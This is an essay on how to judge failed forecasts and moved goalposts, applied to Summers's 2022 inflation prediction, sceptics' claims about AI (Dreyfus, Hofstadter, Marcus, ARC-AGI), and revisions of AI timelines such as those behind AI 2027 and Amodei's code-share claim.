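Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, correctly said in 2021 that the Fed was underestimating inflation. In London in June 2022, he predicted that the United States would need two years of 7.5% unemployment, five years of 6%, or one year of 10% to contain inflation (Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Says US Needs 5% Jobless Rate for Five Years* (2022)).

These look like three rough guesses, but they are the same number. Count how far unemployment is above 5% and multiply by the number of years:

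- 2 × (7.5 − 5) = 5
- 5 × (6 − 5) = 5
- 1 × (10 − 5) = 5

Summers was therefore predicting that inflation wouldn't come down without five "point-years" of unemployment above 5%. This was a much clearer claim than anything the Fed had written about transitory factors. The Fed's policymakers, by contrast, expected unemployment of 4.1% by 2024, with inflation near 2%. Summers called the gap between the two views "immense". A Brookings paper that September also projected that reducing inflation would take at least two years of 6.5% unemployment, according to The Manila Times (2023).

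By the summer of 2024 inflation had fallen from 7.1% to 2.5%, and unemployment was 4.3%, almost a point higher than in early 2023. Unemployment had accumulated no point-years above 5%. The Fed's forecast, which was the rival view, had been close, so Summers's estimate should lose most of its credibility.

Summers could offer two excuses. The first is that he could not have known energy prices would drop, which accounts for much of the fall in inflation in late 2022 on Bernanke and Blanchard's figures. The second is that job vacancies fell far without mass layoffs, as Powell reported, whereas Summers, in work with Blanchard and Alex Domash, had doubted this could happen without a large rise in unemployment. Both excuses identify what went wrong, and the second amounts to saying that the theory was mistaken. The London prediction did not include either as a condition.

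That September, Summers also compared inflation to an infection and said that if the Fed stopped the treatment early, expectations of inflation would "become entrenched" (Fortune (2022)). The Fed kept raising rates until July 2023, so this claim remains untested.

The London prediction failed, and defending it as only a warning would be evasive. The best remaining defense is that inflation had not been "contained", since it was 2.5%, still above the Fed's 2% target, and Powell said in 2024 that the task wasn't complete. But Summers's five point-years of extra unemployment were for the whole reduction, and the country got about nine tenths of it without any of them.

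### Vague words and policies that respond

These disputes would all have been shorter if the predictors had defined a few ordinary words. A critic can sometimes recover the meaning from a number that the author published at about the same time. The Fed never defined "transitory", but its inflation forecast of 2.2% for 2022 comes close to a definition. The signatories of the letter published no such number, so people can still argue about whether the word "risk" excuses them.

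Policy that responds to predictions is harder to deal with. Astronomers' predictions of Neptune's position had no effect on the planet, but central bankers read economists' forecasts and act on them, so a warning can prevent what it predicts. Dorling's joke about capitalists reading Marx and mending their ways describes the same problem, and it has some truth to it, since fear of revolution was one reason governments introduced social insurance.

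This excuse works better for some claims than for others. It doesn't work for Summers, who said that a certain amount of unemployment was *necessary* to bring inflation down, because inflation came down without it, whatever the Fed's reasons for acting. The excuse is stronger for the claim that inflation would have passed without a response, because the response made that impossible to test. Even so, the "fairly quickly" part of the claim had already failed before the first rate rise, since inflation was above 6% by early 2022.

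Forecasters can also say in advance what they expect under each policy. Bernanke and Blanchard did this in June 2023, when there were about 1.8 vacancies for every unemployed worker. If the ratio stayed there, they projected that inflation would slowly rise. If policy brought the ratio down over two years to 1.2, its pre-pandemic level, consumer price inflation would fall to about 2.7%. If the ratio fell to 0.8, inflation would be close to 2%. They called these conditional projections and declined to forecast which path the economy would take. By August 2024 the ratio was back in its pre-pandemic range, and consumer price inflation for July was 2.9%, which fits the middle projection fairly well. The other two projections remain untested because the economy didn't follow those paths.

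## Trying the questions on claims about what AI cannot do

In arguments about AI, people often agree that a machine has done something but disagree about whether it matters. A claim that machines cannot do something is easy to refute, since one counterexample is enough. But the named ability is usually a proxy for something broader, such as thinking or understanding. When a machine acquires the ability, the sceptic has to either give up the proxy or become less confident that machines cannot think or understand.

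### Chess

Believers in AI used chess as a proxy for intelligence as much as sceptics did. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought they were nowhere near succeeding. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he noted that a ten-year-old novice had beaten their program and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. His explanation was that programs count out possible moves one after another, whereas a good player first sees which part of the board matters and then starts counting. He argued that the number of continuations grows so quickly that counting alone should not get far.

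Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself. He protested that he had described only the programs of 1965 and had never said that a computer couldn't play chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, he held that chess, unlike everyday life, is a closed world with fixed rules, where enough calculation can replace insight.

Dreyfus was right about his wording, because the report does not contain the word "never". His explanation held up less well. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so counting did get far, and he should have become less sure that experts' way of seeing a problem is necessary for expert results. His remaining claim, about common sense, was still risky. It fitted what happened to the expert systems of the 1980s, which were programs built from rules that human specialists had written down. *Why AI is Harder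 Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts that these failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on knowledge they weren't aware of. But the claim also gave little reason to expect a machine that could talk sensibly about everyday life, and current language models can. Dreyfus died in 2017, before he could respond to them. A defender could say that his real target was programs that follow explicit rules, which language models are not.

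Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had made a much clearer prediction. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered no, because he expected any program that good to have general intelligence, and thought it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. When Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought," and said he now realised it didn't.

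That is a plain concession, because he stated the old belief and said it was wrong. He also demotes chess, which is a little awkward because the same book repeats computer scientist Larry Tesler's joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. But Hofstadter later questioned the broader belief too, saying in a 2023 interview that language models were making some of his core beliefs about minds and machines collapse.

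### When a passed test turns out to be a poor one

Tesler's joke sums up the critics' best case. Machines have passed tests of chess, Go, reading comprehension and common sense, and each time somebody has argued that the test never required real intelligence. Any one of these arguments may be correct. But if people call each test a poor one only after a machine passes it, then no test result can count against the claim that machines can't think.

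The defenders' best argument is that people chose these tests by thinking about humans. A person who plays chess well can usually do many other things too, so chess ability is a fair sign of general intelligence in people. Nobody knew whether this would hold for machines until someone built one that played chess well.

Bayes' rule shows what the two sides are arguing about. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance that a certain program understands what it reads. A program that understands would pass a reading test 95% of the time. The rest depends on how often a program *without* understanding would pass:

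| Chance of passing without understanding | Belief that the program understands, after it passes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68% |
| 80% | 12% |

A sceptic who called the test a good one beforehand was assuming something like the first row. Switching to the second row after the program passes is the same trick the taxi forecaster used in deciding, after 2030, that regulators had always been likely to interfere. Switching is legitimate only if the sceptic has learned something besides the result, such as how the program passed.

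That evidence was easy to get for Deep Blue, because its engineers explained how it worked and it could do nothing except play chess. Mitchell has similar evidence about the language tests of the late 2010s. Programs had beaten humans on several of them, including the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, but researchers found that programs could often reach the right answers through statistical shortcuts in the data. She attributes some of the confusion to the tests' names, since headlines will naturally be about reading when a program beats people at something called "reading comprehension".

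But her evidence concerned the systems of 2021 and doesn't necessarily apply to later ones. That year she listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected. Five years later, people argue about whether an AI companion can be a real friend. Anyone who says today's models pass tests by using shortcuts has to show that these models do so.

Dreyfus had another reply to progress of this kind, which Mitchell quotes. He called it a fallacy to treat every improvement as a step toward general AI, and his brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The warning is sound, but it can be used to dismiss any achievement, so someone who uses it should be able to say what would count as real progress toward general AI.

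Enthusiasts have moved goalposts too. In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), the computer scientist Darwiche complained that AI researchers had loosened their measures of success. Early researchers judged a translation program by how far it fell short of 100%. By 2017 people mainly used such programs to read foreign web pages, where any rough sense of the text is welcome, so in effect they measured how far the program had risen above 0%. Darwiche thought this had been good for the field, provided that nobody confused the new target with the old one. As a harder test, he asked whether current systems could match a competent middle-school pupil on a set of science questions. His complaint about past standards was fair, but the gap he pointed to closed quickly. In 2019 a program called Aristo scored above 90% on the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam.

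### Patel's defence, and what "AGI" means

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, defended moving the goalposts. He granted that the accusation is often fair, but said that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Researchers had since achieved general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, which he had thought would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yet AI companies weren't earning trillions of dollars. He concluded that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised.

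Much of this reasoning is good. The old claim was that a certain list of abilities would be *sufficient* to automate office work. Models acquired those abilities, but most of the work was still not automated, so the list was incomplete. Patel kept the same target, the work that machines can take over, and openly gave up the abilities as proxies for it. However, his account of what he would have thought in 2020 is a recollection rather than a dated record.

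He also expected that by 2030 the companies would have made progress on continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job as people do) and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he would be saying AGI still needed "X, Y, and Z". Trillions in revenue or full automation of knowledge work by 2030 would refute the revenue forecast, but no outcome could refute the claim about "X, Y, and Z", because he didn't specify what they were. Announcing an excuse in advance is better than inventing it afterwards only if the excuse is specific.

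The argument also depends on an auxiliary assumption, that revenue shows what the models can do. Companies may simply be slow to adopt a new technology. Patel calls that explanation "cope". He says that firms hire people all the time, that a capable AI would be easier to take on than a person, and, citing the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, that skilled immigrants fit into an economy right away. That is a serious reply, but it doesn't settle how much of the shortfall comes from missing abilities. Programming, which Patel himself treats as an exception, would be a good place to look, because programmers adopt new software quickly. If automation goes much faster there than in offices where the models do equally well on trial tasks, slow adoption explains part of the gap. (Patel shortened his own timeline sharply in November 2026, which doesn't affect the logic of the defence.)

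The word "AGI" makes such disputes harder to settle. In an essay quoted by gus1365199, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that the term was more useful when AGI was further away. Around 2006, people used it to contrast hypothetical general systems with programs that did one job, such as filtering spam. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

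In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that human-level AI had already arrived. They reasoned that we credit people with general intelligence without expecting them to be perfect or to know every subject, and that current language models show a comparable range of abilities. Their evidence included a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

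| AGI is a system that can | Used by | Evidence that it isn't here yet |
|---|---|---|
| Match the breadth and depth of an individual person | Chen and colleagues | Broad kinds of thinking at which ordinary people do far better |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Employers still get better work from people in most jobs |
| Completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs | Patel | People still do a good share of those jobs |
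| Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | ARC Prize | A skill that people pick up with less practice |

Patel could agree with Chen and colleagues on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Neither side is moving the goalposts, because they never shared a definition of AGI. The charge applies to someone who makes a prediction under one definition and judges it under another.

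### The ARC-AGI tests

The last definition in the table goes back to François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Very roughly, the credit a system earns for mastering a task is

difficulty of generalising to the task ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience),

averaged over many tasks. This gives a reason why chess is a poor proxy. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, a designer can buy almost any level of skill at chess, and the large denominator leaves little credit for intelligence.

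Chollet also published a test made up of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The solver needs only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, has released two successors, the second of which replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions.

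| Version | Released | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 5% | About 80% (late 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | 24% (2025 contest) | 91.25% (2026 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026), 100% (November 2026) |

OpenAI's o3 model achieved the 80%, while the two contest scores for ARC-AGI-2 come from systems that ran offline on hidden puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, warns that another set of puzzles may have leaked because the organisers had sent them to commercial models, so the offline results are less likely to be contaminated. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the latest contest, led by Yi-Chia Chen. Modest hardware is now enough for a high score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system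 built on an open model that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four graphics cards and twelve hours.

ARC-AGI-3 needs more care because it scores efficiency. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, the score for a completed level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human would score about 63%. At launch the organisers planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many actions as the human, so any level it did finish would earn at least 4%. An average below 1% therefore means that the models of March 2026 failed to finish at least three quarters of the levels, counting later levels for more, as the scoring does.

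In July OpenAI blamed its low scores on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, for throwing away the model's reasoning between moves. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI reran its GPT-5.6 Sol model with settings that kept that reasoning and condensed long histories. The model completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

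ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, also with a harness that preserves reasoning, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

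*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) argues that this was a change of rules in OpenAI's favour, and adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch. The original leaderboard did exclude custom harnesses, with good reason, because engineers could otherwise build their own understanding of the games into the software. But the adapter ARC Prize describes is a general memory aid, and human players can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The title also gives the harness too much credit, since models had gone from below 1% to 62.7% on a standard setup in six months. An accurate record lists both scores with their conditions, as ARC Prize does.

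The larger dispute is about the ARC series as a whole. For gus1365199, it is like a progressive research programme because each version commits its designers in advance to a test of what is missing, much as Le Verrier committed himself to a position for Neptune. The objection is that Le Verrier couldn't choose where Neptune was, whereas ARC's designers look for tasks that people find easy and current systems fail. A low score on the day of release is therefore partly built in and can't count as a successful prediction.

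The objection is right about the launch scores, but at least one of the programme's predictions wasn't built into the test. In 2024 Chollet argued that making language models larger would not solve ARC-AGI-1, and that a system would have to work out something new while taking the test. Many of his opponents expected size to be enough. The biggest models of the time did badly, and o3, which succeeded, used a great deal of computation to reason about each puzzle. That success supports his account of what earlier models lacked, but it doesn't show that anything is still missing.

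A series of tests also needs an end point, or someone can always add another test. ARC Prize says that the tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so an AI that passes one has closed only the gap that test showed. Chollet gave an end point when o3's result came out, writing that AGI will have arrived when nobody can any longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This could happen, and the trend is towards it, since the first version of the test lasted five years and the third lasted under six months. The criterion would be stronger if it included a number, such as one year in which a funded team tries and fails to write such a test.

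So a fourth version would not in itself be an evasion. It would become one if a commentator treated a low first score on it as proof that AI can't reason, after saying the same about the first three versions.

### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the best-known critic of language models, has left a record that is easier to check than most sceptics' because he puts dates on his claims and bets on some of them.

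In March 2022 Marcus published an essay in *Nautilus* called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The title would have led readers to expect progress to slow soon, but it didn't, and GPT-4 came out a year later. In the essay itself, Marcus argued more narrowly that the measures which improved as models grew did not capture real comprehension, and that systems would stay unreliable unless engineers combined neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. This narrower claim held up better. In December 2022 he correctly predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up and make foolish reasoning mistakes. In early 2024 he predicted, again correctly, that several companies would match GPT-4, that a price war would follow, and that nobody would find a robust cure for invented facts that year.

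Marcus's bets are more informative about what would change his mind. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks were to follow a film, follow a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet. In December 2024 Marcus made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who wins if AI manages eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four of the original five tasks are on the new list, which counts in Marcus's favour. But the new list also includes prize-worthy books, screenplays and scientific discoveries, which hardly any human can produce, so passing it would take much more than ordinary human ability.

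The stakes show how little Marcus had to believe to accept. If AI succeeds, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if it fails, Brundage gives $20,000. With p for the probability that AI succeeds, the bet favours Marcus when

20,000 × (1 − p) > 2,000 × p,

which holds for any p below about 0.91. If he loses, it will be embarrassing mainly because of what he has written elsewhere.

Recent results bear on several of the tasks. One asks AI to learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours. By ARC Prize's count, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in games it had never seen, though these are simple puzzle games. Another task concerns checkable proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of them came with a complete proof in Lean,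 a language for computer-checked mathematics. The task's standard of "any published proof" is still higher. In November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Marcus could answer that this is mathematics and not science, or that a person was involved, since the bet asks for discoveries with little or no human help. Neither reply would be an evasion, because both would rest on words he wrote in 2024.

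Marcus's most interesting revision concerns symbols. In July 2025 he argued that new models had vindicated him, because they work much better when they can write and run programs. He had recommended combining networks with symbols for many years, so he didn't invent the idea to fit the result, and people who thought size alone would be enough had expected something else. Frieder's ARC system also works by writing and testing small programs. But ARC Prize found that Astra represented the rules of unfamiliar games in a logical shorthand of its own. This supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful, for which he should take credit, but it should make him less confident that engineers have to build them in.

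### "AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples"

Mathematics provides a narrowed claim that somebody has tested properly. Until recently a sceptic could say that AI couldn't solve important open problems. In May 2026, as The Decoder describes, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, open since 1946. In July an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) dates to 1939, again with a counterexample. Sceptics could then retreat to the narrower claim that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. They had a sensible reason, since a proof has to cover every case, whereas a counterexample is a single object that people can often check quickly, which suits a machine that can try many ideas.

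The claim is also risky, because it implies that as AI's results accumulate, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) tested this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them, then recording which had been solved, by whom and how. In a recent six-month period, 32 of the top 100 problems were solved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and AI solved most of the 32. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

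The human figure matters because the raw share depends on how many open conjectures are false. Let f be the fraction that are false, a the chance that a solver refutes a false one, and b the chance that the same solver proves a true one. Then

counterexamples ÷ proofs = f ÷ (1 − f) × a ÷ b.

A large share of counterexamples could mean that the solver is good at finding them or that many conjectures are false. If humans and AI face the same problems, we can cancel out the share of false conjectures by dividing AI's ratio of counterexamples to proofs by the human ratio. AI's ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and the human ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33. Relative to its strength at proofs, AI is therefore about three quarters as strong at counterexamples as humans are, which is the opposite of what the claim implies.

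The difference between a fifth and a quarter is too small to show that AI is *worse* at counterexamples. The two groups also didn't face quite the same problems, since AI started with those that people had failed to solve. But for the claim to hold, AI's share would have to be much higher than people's. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among 372 results in OpenAI's October release, which is almost the same share, at 21%. OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, so a few famous successes didn't determine the figure.

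In July the narrowed claim was a reasonable guess from a few striking cases, but by December it had failed. Its defenders could retreat again and claim that AI only combines methods people already had. Some evidence supports this. Leech and colleagues note that the text of one of the most important proofs in the October release describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But human mathematicians also combine existing methods much of the time, so this claim also needs a human baseline.

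## Trying the questions on forecasts of AI progress and risk

A forecast that AI will do something by 2027 is wrong if the date passes and AI hasn't done it, but a claim that AI will never do it has no deadline. Several well-known AI forecasters changed their predicted dates to later ones in 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. A critic can check whether they required equally good evidence for both changes.

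### The dates behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a detailed story about the next few years of AI. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading company early in 2027, then takes over AI research, and by the end of that year is superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost everything.

*AI 2027* is named after the year its authors considered most likely for the AI it describes to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later, because they thought AI could easily arrive decades after 2027 but hardly any earlier. Anyone who saw only the title would miss this difference. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch announcement on one author's blog, already said that the medians were later. Without that announcement, the note explaining the difference would look like an excuse, because it appeared on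 the scenario's website in November 2025, when progress had begun to look slow. Newspapers that reported a delay in early 2026 compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. The authors can fairly complain about that, although the title they chose contributed to the confusion.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives median AGI forecasts going back years for two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The table adds their group's later updates. "AGI" here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

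| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | A new argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work (Kokotajlo); the group's first timelines models (Lifland) |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | No leap in 2025 (Kokotajlo); errors in the model, and a study in which AI slowed programmers down (Lifland) |
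| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events slower than the scenario (Kokotajlo); early results from a new model (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with personal adjustments (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in programming |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | A report on Anthropic's rate of progress |

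Before 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland almost always moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, and Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 in late 2024. Moving in one direction for so long suggests that they had been updating too slowly. Since then, their dates have moved both earlier and later, as honest forecasts should.

### How much of the delay was just time passing

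Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from about the middle of 2028 to December 2030, or 29 months. The formula for missed dates accounts for very little of that. Suppose he had given AGI a 3% chance of arriving before January 2026. When it didn't arrive, his median should have moved to the date by which he had originally given AGI a 51.5% chance of arriving. If his cumulative probability was rising by 12 percentage points a year around his original median, that date was only a month and a half later. The other 27 or 28 months had to come from a change of mind about AI, as did nearly all of Lifland's shift of three and a half years.

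Both men gave the right kind of reason. In August 2025 Kokotajlo cited a conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose views that month are in Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that 2025 would bring a leap, perhaps to AI that could do eight-hour programming tasks half the time. Instead, the length of task that AI could manage had been doubling every 135 days, which was faster than the 185 days of 2024 but not a leap. Lifland had found mistakes in his own model. Neither blamed outside events, and a later date was the natural response to evidence that AI was improving more slowly than they had expected.

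AI Futures Project didn't publish how many months each reason accounted for, so it is harder to say whether the delay was the right size. When asked why its forecasters' dates differed so much, it attributed much of the gap to intuition. The delay counts as a refinement, but evidence that the forecasters had privately expected slow progress in 2025 all along would change that verdict.

### The authors grade their scenario

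In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with events and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They converted the pace into dates roughly like this:

new date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the scenario's date) ÷ pace.

In the scenario, the takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence runs from about 21 to about 33 months after April 2025. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI Futures Project put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

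This was much stricter than the way Kurzweil marked his own predictions. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a pace of 75% or 84%, but they thought the lower figure was the better guide. They reported that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had risen surprisingly slowly. By August 2026 they put the pace at 70–90%. They also recorded clear misses. For example, China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

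A critic quoted by Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, pointed out that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. The rest of the scenario depends on *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers, and there the authors estimated that reality had reached only 17% of their prediction. AI Futures Project replied that the scenario had overestimated uplift at the start of 2025, so the grade was arguably too harsh. That is a fair point about the speed of progress since then, but the scenario still got the starting value wrong. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

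### Moving the dates earlier again

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the forecast date of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to program. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most of the reasons mirrored those for the earlier delay. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, had published better measurements, new models had continued the fast trend, and the forecasters now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months.

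A weaker reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He had assumed that an automated coder would need to handle, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years, and he cut that to one year. The cut removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months each, that is about six months, or about a third of the total change. A sceptic who raised the requirement from one year to three because a model had failed to impress them would attract suspicion, and Kokotajlo's cut deserves the same. He did announce it, though, and experience with a model is some evidence of what its scores mean.

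In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that is easier to test. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already making programmers twice as fast, that the excess would double every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20. The wait is then

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months,

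which ends in May 2028. The method also implies a factor of 3 by January 2027 and 5 by June, long before the deadline. The difficulty is measuring it, since a METR study had found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2 while Anthropic's own staff reported 4.

The largest change came in November. After studying Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about test difficulty. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. It withheld from the public version its evidence that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. On these figures, AI multiplies the pace of improvement by about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.7.

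Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They admitted that even the most aggressive version of their model, published in August, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. They looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

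The new forecast can't be an evasion, because it is very risky and will soon fail if it is wrong. But the forecasters may have revised their dates too far. In August, Lifland had given even odds of an automated coder, an easier milestone, by January 2030. If the model was right to give a speed-up of 1.7 a 4% chance, and METR's report was five times as probable with such a speed-up as without one, the speed-up would now be only 17% likely. If the report was twenty times as probable, the figure would be 45%. Someone who is nearly sure of the speed-up must therefore think that the report is extremely reliable or that the model was badly wrong. It is quite possible that the model was badly wrong, and the forecasters also tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But the delay of 2025 had built up over nine months from several kinds of evidence, whereas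 this revision rested mostly on one report with wide error bars. The standard was somewhat lower for evidence of faster progress, which may not be welcome to forecasters who want AI companies to pause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed position. METR had not ruled out faster growth in the computing power available for experiments. According to one model, if that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, this alone would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24. OpenAI's researchers also said in a survey that they would give up about 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI, which implies a far smaller uplift than the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff had reported in an informal poll. Tadepalli calculates that this smaller uplift would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about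 1.1.

Multiplying those two factors gives 1.24 × 1.1, or about 1.4, which is below METR's main interval but inside the wider range. So Tadepalli's explanation works only if METR's central estimate is too high or AI helps Anthropic more than OpenAI. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be higher than the survey implies. Tadepalli's other main objection is harder to answer. METR measured progress in AI research, but people who expect superintelligence to take decades often think the slow part will be gathering data about everything else.

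It is still unclear whether the November change was legitimate refinement or goalpost moving. A second measurement that separates computing power from uplift would help, as would the full evidence behind the first measurement. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", a condition its authors rightly stated in advance. They haven't said how large a slowdown would count as substantial, and should do so before the end of 2027.

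### Amodei and 90% of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought that within three to six months the world would be at a point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. He didn't limit the claim to Anthropic, so a listener would have taken "the code" to mean code across the software industry.

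That October, on stage with Marc Benioff of Salesforce, he said that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies Anthropic worked with.

This changed the scope. AI's share of code across the industry was far below 90%. In April 2025 the head of Google put AI's share of the company's code at well over 30%, and the head of Microsoft put his company's at 20–30%. Late that year DX, a firm that measures programmers' productivity, put the share at about 22% across more than 135,000 developers. Even the narrower claim may have been too high, since an Anthropic spokesperson told *Fortune* in January 2026 that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%. The share also depends on whether "the code" includes short scripts that an engineer runs once and deletes.

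A defender can say that AI was capable enough and that other companies were slow to adopt it. Anthropic is a good place to test that explanation, because its engineers have the best models and are willing to use them. If AI writes 70% or more of the code there, slow adoption elsewhere probably explains a good deal of the gap. But Anthropic is also unusual, because its software is new and its staff know the models well. In May 2025 Boris Cherny, who leads its programming tool Claude Code, said AI had written around 80% of that tool's code. The narrowed claim was therefore nearly true for that team soon after Amodei spoke, so it was never a very risky prediction.

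Amodei was closer on direction than on timing. Todd scored many forecasts against the past 18 months and found AI company leaders only a little too optimistic. Readers who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have been quite accurate.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor proxy for the share of the work it does. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code in February 2026. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) says Anthropic reported that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development that month and more than 26% by August.

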